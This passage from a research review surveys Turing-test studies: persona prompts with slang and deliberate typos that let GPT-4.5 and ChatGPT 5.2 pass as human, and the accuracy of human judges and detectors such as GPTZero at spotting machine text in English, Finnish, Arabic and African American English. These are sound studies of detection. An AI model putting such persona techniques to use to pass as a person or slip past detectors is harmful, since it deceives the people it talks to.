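| Casual young character, first version | Some: 12% of 16 games | Many: 39% of 90 games |
| Casual young character, second version | Few: 35% of 57 games | Some: 50% of 854 games |

The pass rate rose each time, which is decent evidence that errors help, but the size of each increase is much less certain. The first is small enough to be due to chance, and the second is based on 16 games. The software also gave more games to prompts that were doing well, so a prompt that had bad luck early got fewer chances to recover.

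Another comparison in the same study is a reason to be cautious about explaining these numbers by style. Jones and Bergen kept the best prompt but lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, from 1 to 0.7. The pass rate fell from 50% to 30%, a bigger drop than the one from asking for fewer errors. With other prompts, lowering the temperature made little difference or raised the pass rate. Jones and Bergen found it hard to say what made any prompt effective, because small edits often had unexpected results.

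More slang doesn't always help. The most successful prompt in 2023 was a lightly edited version of one that had passed 39% of the time, and the edits told the model to be less informal. The new prompt warned against overusing slang and abbreviations, especially at the start of a chat with a stranger. It allowed "bet" and "fr" but banned "mate" and "innit" as dated. Jones and Bergen cataloged judges' reasons for suspecting a machine, including the overuse of words like "mate" and "amigo" and a dialect that doesn't match where the witness claims to live.

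Rathi and colleagues' study suggests that attitude matters too. Its sarcastic version of GPT-4o, whose instructions concerned mood, passed more than twice as often as the version with minimal instructions. The informal version did better still, by 20 points, but it differed from the sarcastic one in character as well as typing style, so the gap can't be attributed to slang and errors alone.

In the 2026 test, GPT-4.5 gained 33 points from the persona on Prolific, where the human witnesses were about 39 on average, and 41 points among students of about 21. Llama gained about the same in both groups. This suggests that the persona didn't win because a 19-year-old's texting looked more human than the careful messages of older people, since it should then have helped more on Prolific. Machines, even ELIZA, won more often on Prolific whatever their prompt, so the students were probably better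 judges in general or more convincing witnesses. They could also quiz each other about the latest slang or where to eat lunch on campus. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time.

Jones and Bergen consider the objection that the persona won by superficial tricks of grammar and vocabulary. They reply that tricks can't fully explain the win, because in a three-party test the machine must seem more human than a real person, not merely plausible. But a machine that matches a judge's idea of a person can beat a real person who doesn't, as the profiles that Jakesch and colleagues selected to fit the stereotype did, and this weakens the reply. Jones and Bergen in effect accept this later in the paper, where they explain that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's expectations.

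They also suggest that the human witnesses might have equaled the machine if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. That would be a useful experiment, because the machine had detailed directions, while the people had only been asked to convince the judge that they were human. Simply telling people to sound human would probably not be enough, since those who got that instruction from Kleinberg and colleagues barely changed how they wrote.

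Casual typing probably helped the machines. Judges named it as a reason for their verdicts, and asking the machines for more errors raised the pass rate in all three comparisons. But the persona's short answers, modest knowledge and indifference probably helped a good deal too. To separate these effects, a researcher could take one set of replies and change only the slang and punctuation. A Turing test has also been run in Finnish, where everyday speech differs visibly from the written standard.

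### The same conversations, judged by software

Hager and colleagues turned the transcripts of the 2026 test into a benchmark for software. Each of its 557 items is a pair of conversations, one with a human witness and one with a machine, and the task is to pick the human. The original judges had picked correctly in 55% of these pairs overall, 68.5% when the machine had no persona and 39.9% when it had one.

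The pairs without a persona are not quite a fair comparison, because about half of them include ELIZA or GPT-4o, which were never given a persona. In Jones and Bergen's full results for GPT-4.5 and Llama alone, judges were right 63% of the time without the persona and 35% with it. This 28-point drop is almost the same as the benchmark's, so the inclusion of ELIZA and GPT-4o doesn't explain the benchmark's drop.

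| Judge | No persona | Persona | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original test | 68.5% | 39.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% | 77.9% |
| GPTZero | Little difference | Little difference | 89.4% |

The two best language models were almost always right when the machine had no persona, but only somewhat better than guessing when it had one. Their accuracy fell even more than people's did, though from a much higher starting point. Both are newer than the models they judged, and Hager and colleagues note that their training may have included text from those older models. Many other models did poorly. GPT-3.5 was right only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing, as human judges also were when the machine had a persona.

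The persona hardly affected GPTZero, a commercial detector. Hager and colleagues say it relies on how probable a language model would find each word, given the words before it. A model can drop its apostrophes and write "ngl" but still choose words in a way that such a detector can recognize. This approach failed on ELIZA, whose text doesn't come from a language model, and GPTZero was right only 59% of the time. ELIZA's text is obviously mechanical to a reader, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time.

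GPTZero's 89.4% accuracy also depends on comparing two witnesses when exactly one is a machine. Its accuracy was 77% when it labeled each witness separately, a task closer to the situation of someone who gets a message from a stranger.

The benchmark also gives some evidence about whether vocabulary is a valid cue. Hager and colleagues trained a simple classifier on how often each witness used each word, and it was right 47% of the time, no better than guessing. A small neural network trained on the full conversations reached 78%, so the conversations contained differences that word counts did not capture. This doesn't prove that slang was useless as a clue, because the data included machines with and without the persona. If slang pointed to a person in one case and to a machine in the other, the two effects could have canceled out. A judge in the original test had the same problem, because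 she didn't know which kind of machine she had been paired with.

One of the published pairs shows how little slang can help a judge tell a person from a machine. Hager and colleagues don't say which witness was the machine. The first likes hiking and writes "hbu" and "prob", the same abbreviations that had convinced the judge in Rathi and colleagues' study. The second plays video games and writes "fr" and "ngl". The second is probably the machine, because its hobby and slang come from the persona prompt, although it breaks the prompt's rule against apostrophes by writing "haven't". A judge who hadn't read the prompt would see only two young people from San Diego talking about their free time.

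In the 2026 test, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted a judge's accuracy, although frequent users have been better judges in other work. Longer conversations did not reliably make the test easier for the software. Hager and colleagues suggest that extra messages may give a judge more evidence but also give the machine more chances to act out its character.

### Imitating a particular person

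Casual typing can at best suggest that a writer is human, and many people don't type casually. But a friend knows how a particular person writes. Wellyanto and colleagues based their Personal Imitation Game on this familiarity. A judge chats with two people she knows, one of whom is pretending to be the other, and has to pick the genuine one. They discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that the judge can't find the answer by asking personal questions.

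Ten groups of three friends played 30 rounds, and the judges were right in 17, which is no better than chance for a sample of that size. In interviews afterward, players often mentioned word choice, typos, punctuation and emojis. One described their own style as "a little more formal with no shorthands", so that player's friends would have more reason to suspect a message full of "hbu" and "prob" than one written in tidy sentences.

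The researchers then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to build a machine that imitated the lead author. They gave it access to an archive of 434,085 messages he had sent or received over about ten years, along with a description of his writing style, his personality test results and a short autobiography. Judges who knew him preferred the machine to a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds and picked the author himself over the machine in 13 of 20, but chance could explain either result.

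The study records which features of style the players noticed, but not whether those features led them to the right answer. The machine's prompt also combined the style of the man it imitated with his personality and life story, so even if the machine had clearly won, the result would not have shown which of the three had fooled his friends.

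## A Turing test in Finnish

Finns write newspapers and official letters in a standard language that few people speak at home. In conversation they use *puhekieli*, the spoken language, which has its own pronouns, verb forms and word endings. "I am" is *minä olen* in standard Finnish but usually *mä oon* in speech. Almost any Finnish sentence shows which register a witness is using, whereas a casual message in English may differ from a careful one by only a few abbreviations and missing apostrophes. A machine that had learned its Finnish mainly from published text should therefore be easy to catch.

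Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a Turing test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026. The judges did no better than guessing, and those who picked a witness because it used spoken Finnish were usually wrong.

### Why Finnish looked like a hard test

Before collecting any data, the two researchers registered a prediction that judges would beat chance. They reasoned that Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from, and that publicly available Finnish may not resemble everyday talk. Language technologists have had to organize a large collection of spontaneous speech to fill that gap. The researchers also expected Finns to know what a chatbot sounds like, because Finland has one of Europe's highest rates of AI use. Of the 66 people who signed up for the study, 83% used language models and 18% used them daily.

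The last reason came from games in which people imitate other people. Second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as part of the Finnish majority, even though they had grown up in Finland. This was unusual, because minorities had generally imitated majorities better than the reverse, according to *The Native Finns and the Finnish Somali* (2018). If people raised in the country struggled, a machine might be expected to do worse.

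The reasons were sensible, but two look weaker in hindsight. Even a small share of a model's training text can contain many Finnish forum posts. People who use chatbots every day mostly see their default style, so these judges may have learned to expect formal Finnish from a machine.

### How the game worked

Of the 66 people who signed up, 36 completed a game. Each was a judge and a human witness at the same time, switching between the two roles on one screen. The judge typed any question and saw two answers side by side, one from another participant and one from ChatGPT. She picked the one she thought was human, rated her confidence from 1 ("uncertain") to 4 ("completely certain") and gave a reason. After at least three such rounds, she made a final choice based on the whole conversation. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes and produced 178 verdicts on individual questions, about five per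 judge, and 36 final ones.

Because judges explained every verdict, Segersven and Henttonen could match each reason to the two answers that had prompted it.

The researchers also wanted to keep their own ideas about human writing out of the machine's instructions, so they asked ChatGPT to suggest a prompt that would make a language model answer credibly. They told it that they were running a Turing test as part of a study of language and culture, but did not mention slang or spoken Finnish. ChatGPT wrote a prompt describing a student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who is used to typing quickly on a phone. It included instructions to use short answers, incomplete sentences, small hesitations and "everyday expressions", and to avoid lists, textbook structure and "continual friendly validation".

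This is close to the casual persona that Jones and Bergen had found by trial and error in English. Bergen had suggested that models could seem human but might be less able to work out how to do it. ChatGPT 5.2 produced a usable recipe from a single request, which counts against that view for newer models. Advice from years of online discussion of the English tests may have helped, since the model's training text could have included it.

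Segersven and Henttonen added one instruction of their own to the prompt, that each answer should be about as long as the human's. (They describe this as matching the number of words, but the prompt specifies characters.) This stopped judges from spotting the machine by its long replies. The researchers accept that it may have helped the machine, but cannot say by how much. Controlling length was reasonable for a study of language, but judges outside the laboratory can often use length as a clue.

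### The identification ratio

Researchers who study these games usually report an identification ratio instead of plain accuracy:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided).

The ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct, −1 if every verdict is incorrect and 0 at chance. Segersven and Henttonen counted a verdict as undecided if the judge gave it the lowest confidence rating. Of the 178 question-by-question verdicts, 66 were correct, 70 incorrect and 42 undecided, so the ratio is (66 − 70) / 178, or −0.02.

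If undecided judges had guessed at random, overall accuracy would have been (1 + ratio) / 2. A ratio of −0.02 is therefore equivalent to 49% accuracy, and a ratio of 0.5 to 75%.

Seeing the whole conversation made judges more decisive but hardly more accurate. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, for a ratio of 0.03. This is not significantly different from 0, so the machine passed by the rule the researchers had set in advance.

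But with only 36 judges, the rule was fairly easy to satisfy. The published mean and spread imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.36, or an accuracy of 35% to 68%. Judges with a modest ability to spot the machine could easily have produced this result. The question-by-question verdicts narrow the range to about 40% to 57%, so the judges were probably not much better than chance.

The interval is also consistent with part of Segersven and Henttonen's original prediction, that Finnish judges would do better than American ones. Against GPT-4.5 with its persona, American judges were right 27% of the time, a ratio of −0.46. The Finnish judges did better than that, but the model, the prompt and the length of the games were all different, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with language.

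### What the judges went by

A ratio near 0 can mean that every judge was guessing, or that good clues and bad ones canceled each other out. To find out which, the two researchers read all 178 exchanges and sorted them by the main reason for the judge's verdict.

| Strategy | What the judge relied on | Verdicts | Ratio | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Word choice, grammar, typing errors, spoken forms | 58 | −0.35 | 33% |
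| Selfhood | Memories, feelings, tastes, routines | 73 | 0.14 | 57% |
| Technical | What language models supposedly can or cannot do | 24 | 0.29 | 65% |
| Situated | Bodily experience and physical surroundings | 14 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Sequential | Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 | 44% |

Judges did worst when they relied on language. Without the 58 verdicts based on language, the other 120 have a ratio of about 0.13, or 57% accuracy. The overall ratio was −0.02 because judges were only slightly better than chance at spotting the machine on other grounds and strongly tended to misread its language.

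Segersven and Henttonen call language the most widely used strategy, which is true if one counts judges: 30 of the 36 used it at least once, and half of them started with it. Selfhood accounts for more of the verdicts and worked somewhat better than chance, but judges who had used selfhood at least once ended the game less confident than those who had not. A question about someone's childhood rarely gets a conclusive answer, while a spoken verb form looks like hard evidence.

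The categories are rough. The two researchers first sorted the 178 exchanges separately and disagreed about 69 of them, which is moderate agreement (kappa = 0.46), then settled the differences by discussion. Random disagreements tend to blur the contrast between strategies, so they probably don't explain why the language strategy did so badly. The figures for the smaller groups are much less certain. The technical strategy has the best ratio, but it is based on 24 verdicts and falls just short of statistical significance.

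### The verdicts that cited spoken Finnish

The clearest evidence about register, which does not depend on this sorting, comes from 23 verdicts in which 16 judges named *puhekieli* as a reason. They took it as a sign of a person every time. Two of these verdicts were correct, 15 incorrect and 6 undecided. The ratio is (2 − 15) / 23, or −0.57, equivalent to an accuracy of 22%.

Someone who guessed at random in 17 cases would get two or fewer right only about one time in 850. The real odds are less extreme, because some judges contributed more than one verdict, but bad luck is still an unlikely explanation. A judge who reversed the rule and picked the witness with the more formal Finnish would have been right in 15 of the 17 decided cases. The second row of the worked example shows this situation.

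No judge in this group treated *puhekieli* (spoken Finnish) as suspicious. In the English tests, some judges called a witness a machine because its slang seemed overdone. Finnish judges may be less wary because nearly everyone speaks *puhekieli*, so a witness who uses it doesn't seem to be putting on an act.

These 23 verdicts are not a random sample of the answers. Judges are likely to mention spoken language when one answer is noticeably more colloquial than the other, and may have ignored it when both witnesses wrote the same way. Segersven and Henttonen did not count how many human and machine answers were colloquial overall, so the study measures judges' use of the cue directly, but the cue's validity only where a judge happened to comment. *Puhekieli* is also a register, not a regional dialect. Other researchers have tested regional dialect with posts in Arabic.

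One exchange shows how the mistake happened. The judge asked what tips the witnesses would give their 10-year-old selves. The first witness said not to worry so much about other people's opinions, that "Things aren't always gonna work out as planned", and to do what you enjoy even if it is a little embarrassing. The second advised taking up exercise earlier, not rushing to decide on a career, and buying Bitcoin immediately after turning 18.

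The judge chose the first witness, which was the machine, and gave two reasons. A comma was missing, and word forms such as *mee* (translated as "gonna") were closer to spoken language. *Mee* is the everyday form of *mene*, from the verb "to go", and the Finnish original has several others like it:

| Machine's wording | Standard Finnish | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *et* | *että* | that |
| *muut ajattelee* | *muut ajattelevat* | others think |
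| *ei mee* | *ei mene* | doesn't go |
| *ne olis* | *ne olisivat* | they would be |

These are regular features of spoken Finnish, not mistakes, and a model can learn them from online conversations as it learns any other grammar. The human's answer was in standard Finnish and had five commas, while the machine's had one.

The judge's reasons were about the witnesses' spelling, not what they said, although the question invited a comparison of their lives. Segersven and Henttonen observe that the machine's advice was about attitudes, while the human's was more specific and concrete. The machine's advice would suit almost any child. The Bitcoin tip sounds more like a particular person's regret, although a model could have written that too.

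### A mismatch between ability and belief

Segersven and Henttonen explain the result by saying that ChatGPT 5.2 wrote convincing *puhekieli*, while the judges assumed a machine could not. The judges' rule would have worked if the model had written poor *puhekieli*, and they would have looked for something else had they known how well it could write.

The 23 verdicts support this explanation, since the judges said that spoken language suggested a person. But the gap alone does not explain why judges who relied on this rule did so much worse than chance. If the people and the machine had used *puhekieli* equally often, these judges would have been right about half the time. They were wrong in 15 of 17 cases, so they must usually have been comparing a casual machine with a more formal person.

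The design made such comparisons likely. The machine was prompted to avoid formal writing, while the human witnesses had only minimal instructions. They were answering questions for a university study in a web browser, a setting where many people would use correct Finnish. Those who signed up were 37 on average, older than anyone described in the prompt. Segersven and Henttonen do not report how formally the human witnesses wrote overall, so this explanation is based on the design, the pattern of errors and the one exchange they print.

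Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) describe a related difficulty in *The Modified Imitation Game*: a judge who compares two answers may do badly because the genuine one is unconvincing, even if the imitation is unremarkable. In their study of blind and sighted people describing how they cross a street, they showed judges one answer at a time. Doing the same in Finnish would show whether judges trust *puhekieli* by itself or only when the other witness sounds stiff. It would also help to tell half of the human witnesses to write as they would to a friend. In a group chat where everyone writes *puhekieli*, the cue would probably be useless rather than misleading.

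### When people imitate people

Sociologists had been playing this kind of game for two decades, mostly without machines. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016), Harry Collins of Cardiff University describes how a judge from one group questions a fellow member and an outsider who pretends to belong. In *Groups and Individuals* (2019), Evans, Collins and colleagues expect outsiders to do well if they have had plenty of contact with the group, because they will know what a real member would say. Blind people, who spend their lives talking with sighted people, passed as sighted far more successfully than sighted people passed as blind (86% against 13%).

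Collins also tried the game himself. He had never done the work of a gravitational-wave physicist, but he had learned to talk like one by spending decades in their company. He and a real specialist answered the same seven technical questions, with no mathematics allowed, and nine other specialists compared the answers. Seven could not tell who was who, and the other two took Collins for the physicist.

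Most outsiders have not had those years, and their writing shows it. In *Exploring Groupness*, Segersven, Arminen and Simonen (2020) had active Christians and nonreligious people in Finland try to identify members of their own group, and found that language was one of four strategies that separated the groups. In *Searching for lasting biculturalism* (2023), Finland's Swedish-speaking minority and Finnish-speaking majority had similar values and experiences but differed in knowledge and linguistic style. Language has consistently been the most accurate clue in games between human groups, according to Segersven and Henttonen, but it became the least accurate when the impostor was a machine.

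The reversal makes sense because people and models learn a group's language differently. A person usually picks it up by living among the group's members, so someone who writes like an insider has probably had an insider's experiences. A model can learn the same language from text without having any of those experiences. Judges who relied on *puhekieli* were using a rule that works well on people and once worked on computers too. In 2016 Collins still described fluent speech by a machine as "a distant dream".

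In a pilot study, Segersven and Arminen's *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (2025), rock climbers questioned a fellow climber and ChatGPT-4. The model passed in several areas of conversation but fell short on experience, especially bodily experience. Segersven and Mannila (2025) explain in *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game* that it had the jargon and the facts but did not convincingly describe fear or the discipline of training.

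Questions about the body may not expose every machine. In the Finnish test, the 14 verdicts that relied on bodily or physical experience had a ratio of exactly 0. ChatGPT 5.2 is newer than the climbers' model and may describe such experience better. Climbers also have an advantage over Finns in general, because they all know how it feels to be frightened on a rock face and can ask about it. Fourteen verdicts are too few to choose between these explanations.

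Style can still reveal a machine. Segersven and Mannila reproduce an exchange in which a professional programmer asked two witnesses what they do when they are stuck on a task. One listed steps, from checking the error messages to asking colleagues. The other said that it depended on the problem. The programmer correctly identified the second as human, partly because the first answer, "with its commas", read like a list. The judge who was fooled by *mee* had also associated careful punctuation with machines. This clue probably worked for the programmer because that machine was still writing like an assistant, while the prompt in the Finnish test had told ChatGPT not to.

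## Dialect in writing: Arabic, African American English and Cockney

Most of the judges so far have been students or people paid to take part online. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, wanted to know how well people could do at their best, so they used 19 specialists in language technology, from fourth-year undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. The specialists judged nearly 9,000 examples in nine languages, each working in their native language, and were right 87.6% of the time on average.

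Judges' accuracy at telling human from machine writing in Arabic ranged from perfect to no better than chance. Arabic speakers share a formal written variety, Modern Standard Arabic, which newspapers use, but they use regional dialects in conversation and often on social media. The judge picked the human article every time in one set of 100 pairs of news articles, and 92.7% of the time in another set of 1,000 pairs. On 900 tweets in four dialects, accuracy was 50.1%.

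A third of the tweets were real. GPT-4o wrote another third, and Qwen2, a small model from Alibaba, wrote the rest. The prompt asked only for a random tweet in the dialect. One judge, an undergraduate, saw one tweet at a time and said whether a person or a machine had written it. The table shows how often the judge was right.

| Dialect | Real tweets | GPT-4o tweets | Qwen2 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
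| Egyptian | 52.0% | 53.3% | 58.7% |
| Moroccan | 54.0% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| Levantine | 69.3% | 14.7% | 58.7% |
| Gulf | 81.3% | 26.7% | 30.7% |

In Levantine Arabic, the dialect group of Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and Palestine, the judge labeled 85.3% of GPT-4o's tweets as human, compared with 69.3% of the real tweets. Each figure comes from about 75 tweets, though, and Levantine was the only dialect in which GPT-4o's tweets were labeled as human more often than real ones. Across all four dialects, the judge labeled as human 63% of GPT-4o's tweets, 64% of the real ones and 51% of Qwen2's.

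The judge answered "human" more readily for Gulf and Levantine Arabic than for the other two dialects, which explains most of the difference between dialects in the table. In Gulf Arabic, the judge gave that answer for 81% of the real tweets and 71% of the machine ones, compared with 52% and 44% in Egyptian. The judge was about equally poor at all four dialects, with accuracy between 52% and 55% in each when real and machine tweets are weighted equally. Wang and colleagues don't report which dialect the judge spoke, so it is unclear whether people are more likely to answer "human" when a dialect is unfamiliar.

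### Why the tweets were hard to judge

Wang and colleagues blame the tweets' short length and add that the four dialects made the task harder. Their data can't separate the two effects. The tweets also differed from the news articles in register, as well as length, and the judge had no second text for comparison. The researchers had removed usernames and tidied the real tweets into sentences, which may have erased some of the irregularities that mark a person's writing. There was only one judge, so the score may depend more on that person than on the tweets.

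The news results suggest that dialect mattered less than the raw scores imply. Judges of the news articles relied heavily on layout. GPT-4o broke its articles into short sections and sometimes used Markdown, the asterisks and number signs that chatbots use for bold type and headings. The human articles were solid blocks of text, possibly because of how they were collected. Tweets don't have these layout clues. The researchers then told GPT-4o to write one untidy paragraph, avoid Markdown and include more figures and dates, and the judge's accuracy on one set of articles fell from 100% to 66%. A new prompt for the other set lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 52.0%, about as low as for the tweets, even though these were news articles and the judge saw them in pairs.

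A judge comparing pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia introductions was right 50.7% of the time with no regional dialect involved, which is another reason for caution about the effect of dialect. Measuring that effect would require tweets on the same subjects in dialect and in Standard Arabic, and more than one judge.

The judge of the tweets was suspicious of formulaic emojis, misused local expressions and subjects too trivial for anyone to post about, but got little help from vocabulary because the models had learned the words native speakers use. Qwen2 also mixed dialects and inserted foreign words into its sentences. Mixed dialect is a promising cue because readers have to know the dialects to notice it, and it may help explain why the judge caught 49% of Qwen2's tweets but only 37% of GPT-4o's.

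### Missing local detail

The tweet results seem to conflict with another finding by Wang and colleagues, that machine text lacked regional, cultural and religious detail. Hindi journalists used idioms and Urdu words that GPT-4o left out. People who summarized Arabic articles used religious language accurately, while the model used standard phrasing. Kazakh Wikipedia articles had more references to Kazakh culture when people wrote them.

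These observations come from news, summaries and encyclopedia articles, where a reader can notice that cultural references are missing. Most real tweets don't mention a local custom or a saint's day, so a tweet without one isn't suspicious. The judges also based these lists on their own impressions, and nobody counted the cultural references, so it is uncertain whether this cue is valid.

The judges then wrote new prompts to tell the models what had been missing. On the 13 sets of texts they judged again, average accuracy fell from about 88% to 72.5%. For the dialect tweets, the new prompt instructed GPT-4o to draw on human emotions and experiences. The judge thought 53% of 200 new tweets fully closed the gap, 29% partly closed it and 18% did not. GPT-4o often added irrelevant hashtags and gave even bad experiences a hopeful ending, which the judge found easy to recognize. But Wang and colleagues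 did not repeat the detection test on the tweets, and the judge had scored close to chance on the old ones, so the judge's opinion is weak evidence of how convincing the new ones were.

Local detail was among the hardest things to add by instruction. GPT-4o, writing in Kazakh about Stephen King's novel *It*, did not recognize the name, credited the book to a prominent Kazakh author and made up parts of the plot. With a new prompt, its Arabic summaries often stressed religious themes and became more emotional. Telling a model what its writing lacks can therefore make it overcorrect. Readers may not mind, since two Arabic speakers preferred machine text at least two-thirds of the time for both summaries and tweets.

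### African American English, rated by Black Americans

Many African Americans, though not all, speak African American English, and so do some other people. This variety of English has its own grammatical rules. For example, "He be doing too much" means that he habitually does too much, and linguists call this use of the verb habitual *be*. Speakers may also leave out a form of "to be", as in "Your mama a weight-lifter", which linguists call a null copula.

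In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 228 Black Americans familiar with African American English to rate how authentic passages of it sounded. Each rater saw the opening of a real interview or tweet, followed by a highlighted continuation. The continuation was either the speaker's own words or written by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral, and the raters did not know which. They rated their agreement with six statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average scores for three of the statements.

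| Who wrote the continuation | Has features of the dialect: interviews | Has features of the dialect: tweets | Sounds like a Black American: interviews | Sounds like a Black American: tweets | Mocks the dialect: tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.18 | −0.57 | 0.39 | −0.30 | −0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.79 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Mixtral | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.37 | −0.20 |

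All three models scored higher than people on the first two statements, and GPT-4o mini's lead was statistically significant every time. Raters also found the machine continuations at least as coherent as the real ones. The exception was Llama 3's tweets, which raters on average found slightly mocking and more offensive than the real ones.

Sandoval and colleagues expected the models to do badly but conclude that the machine text was about as authentic as real speech. The comparison favored the models in several ways. They had instructions to use the dialect and two to five real examples to follow, while someone telling an interviewer about her childhood isn't trying to demonstrate her dialect. (Without suitable examples, the models often refused, ignored the instruction or went off topic.) The interview transcripts also contained marks for laughter and the like, which the researchers say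 may have made real speech look awkward.

The real tweets were an especially weak standard for comparison. They came from a collection of African American English, but raters saw no more of the dialect in them (−0.57) than in continuations from public radio interviews in mainstream English (−0.55). Many of the highlighted passages probably contained little dialect.

Average scores also hide some bad failures. In one interview, Mixtral wrote "ah managed tuh keep mah grades up", and a rater strongly agreed that the passage mocked Black Americans. The phrase only respells ordinary words to suggest an accent and has no distinctive grammar. Sandoval and colleagues point out that using more dialect than people use in real speech could itself seem excessive to some speakers.

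Raters were not asked to identify who wrote each passage, so the study does not measure detection accuracy. But a judge who took authentic-sounding dialect as a sign of a human author would often have picked GPT-4o mini's continuation over the real one as the human text.

In a separate survey of 104 Black Americans, most wanted mainstream English for email, but they were more open to software that adapts to the writer's dialect when it completes text messages. If phones start doing this, a message in African American English could come from a real speaker and still be partly written by a machine.

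### How often models use the grammar

In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) wrote software to count seven grammatical features of the dialect in 272 real interviews and about 110,000 real tweets. They then had Gemma 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini each produce 1,000 interviews and large batches of tweets. The prompts asked for the dialect but gave no examples and named no features. The table shows how many of every 10,000 sentences in the tweets contained each of the five most common features.

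| Feature | Example | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ain't* | "I ain't doing all that" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Habitual *be* | "He be doing too much" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| *Done* for a completed action | "I done lost my wallet" | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |
| Multiple negatives | "I don't never have no problems" | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Null copula | "Your mama a weight-lifter" | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |

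Llama 3 used *ain't* more than three times as often as people did and almost never used habitual *be*. GPT-4o mini did roughly the reverse. Gemma 2 used nearly every dialect feature less often than people did, partly because its sentences were about a quarter shorter.

At these rates, a single feature reveals little about the author, because it can point to a person or a machine depending on the model. Suppose a reader sees equal numbers of sentences by people and by Llama 3. People would have written 242 / (242 + 881), or 22%, of the sentences containing *ain't*. If the model were GPT-4o mini instead, they would have written 68%. The pattern reverses for habitual *be*, where people would have written about nine in ten of the sentences in the mix with Llama 3 but only a third in the mix with GPT-4o mini. Readers will also rarely be able to use these clues, since even *ain't* appears in only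 about one in 40 sentences by people.

A model's use of dialect can also vary with the kind of text. GPT-4o mini used habitual *be* twice as often as people did in tweets but less than half as often in interviews. In interviews, it used *ain't* in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sentences, compared with 85 for people and 254 for Gemma 2.

Models also use the features after different words than people do. In the real interviews, speakers used habitual *be* most readily after "everybody", where none of the three models ever used it. Speakers also often used *ain't* after "he" and "she", which no model did. Dunlap and McCoy suggest that training may discourage language that looks improper, or that models mix the dialect with others that share some of its grammar, such as Southern American English.

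The counts for common features are more trustworthy than those for rare ones. Dunlap and McCoy checked their software on a small sample of sentences they had labeled by hand, and it was right at least 96% of the time for every feature. But double comparatives such as "more happier" appear in fewer than four of every 10,000 interview sentences, so a program that never found one would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The real tweets also date mostly from 2013, and their collectors chose them because the users seemed likely to write in the dialect, without confirming that they spoke it.

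### Stereotypes in the imitation interviews

Dunlap and McCoy also read ten machine-written interviews from each model. The prompt asked only for the life story of an African American man or woman from a particular city, but the interviews kept repeating the same stories. The speakers had absent fathers and grew up poor in violent neighborhoods, then escaped through basketball or the army. Llama 3 described "the drug dealers on the corners" and sirens at night. Some of the interviews also expressed pride in Black history or described mentoring young people. The short tweets mostly lacked these themes.

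GPT-4o mini's sentences were more positive than those in the real interviews, averaging 0.26 on a standard sentiment scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.14 for people's. Stories of hardship often became uplifting lessons. GPT-4o's Arabic tweets were also too hopeful.

Dunlap and McCoy do not say how often the real interviews mention poverty or crime, so it is hard to tell how much the models exaggerated. The repetition is better evidence of machine writing than any one theme, because many real people have played basketball and joined the army, but a thousand of them would not describe it in the same phrases. A judge who reads only one interview can't see the repetition, and she may even find a stereotyped story more believable, as judges did with online profiles chosen to fit their expectations.

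### Sounding right and matching real usage

The two studies of African American English seem to disagree. Sandoval and colleagues' raters saw more of the dialect in GPT-4o mini's interviews than in real ones, while Dunlap and McCoy found that the same model's interviews used six of the seven features less often than people did. The prompts may explain some of the difference, since only Sandoval and colleagues gave the model real examples.

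But a rater, like a judge in a chat, also relies on the few features that stand out. In one continuation, GPT-4o mini wrote that the teachers "be lookin' out for the kids". A reader can identify the dialect from that one habitual *be*, the dropped *g* and a "tryna" later in the passage. Dunlap and McCoy's software would count only the *be*. A passage can therefore sound right to a speaker of the dialect even if the model uses *be* only half as often as it should.

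People use more dialect in some passages of speech than in others, and a stretch of real interview may contain none of the dialect's best-known features. Raters may then see less dialect in a real speaker's words than in an imitation that packs several features into each paragraph. This is probably one reason the real interviews scored only 0.18 for dialect features. A real speaker who happens to be using little dialect could seem less authentic than a machine, just as readers can wrongly suspect people who write non-standard or second-language English of using one.

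### Two versions of Cockney

Sandoval and colleagues' raters did not know who had written each passage. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested what happens when readers know, or think they know, who wrote a text. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They took 30 versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. One of the styles was Cockney, the working-class dialect of London.

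Given Wright's version and GPT-4's side by side, 556 people and 13 language models picked the better match for the style. Some got no author labels, some got correct ones, and some got swapped ones, which put Queneau's name on GPT-4's text.

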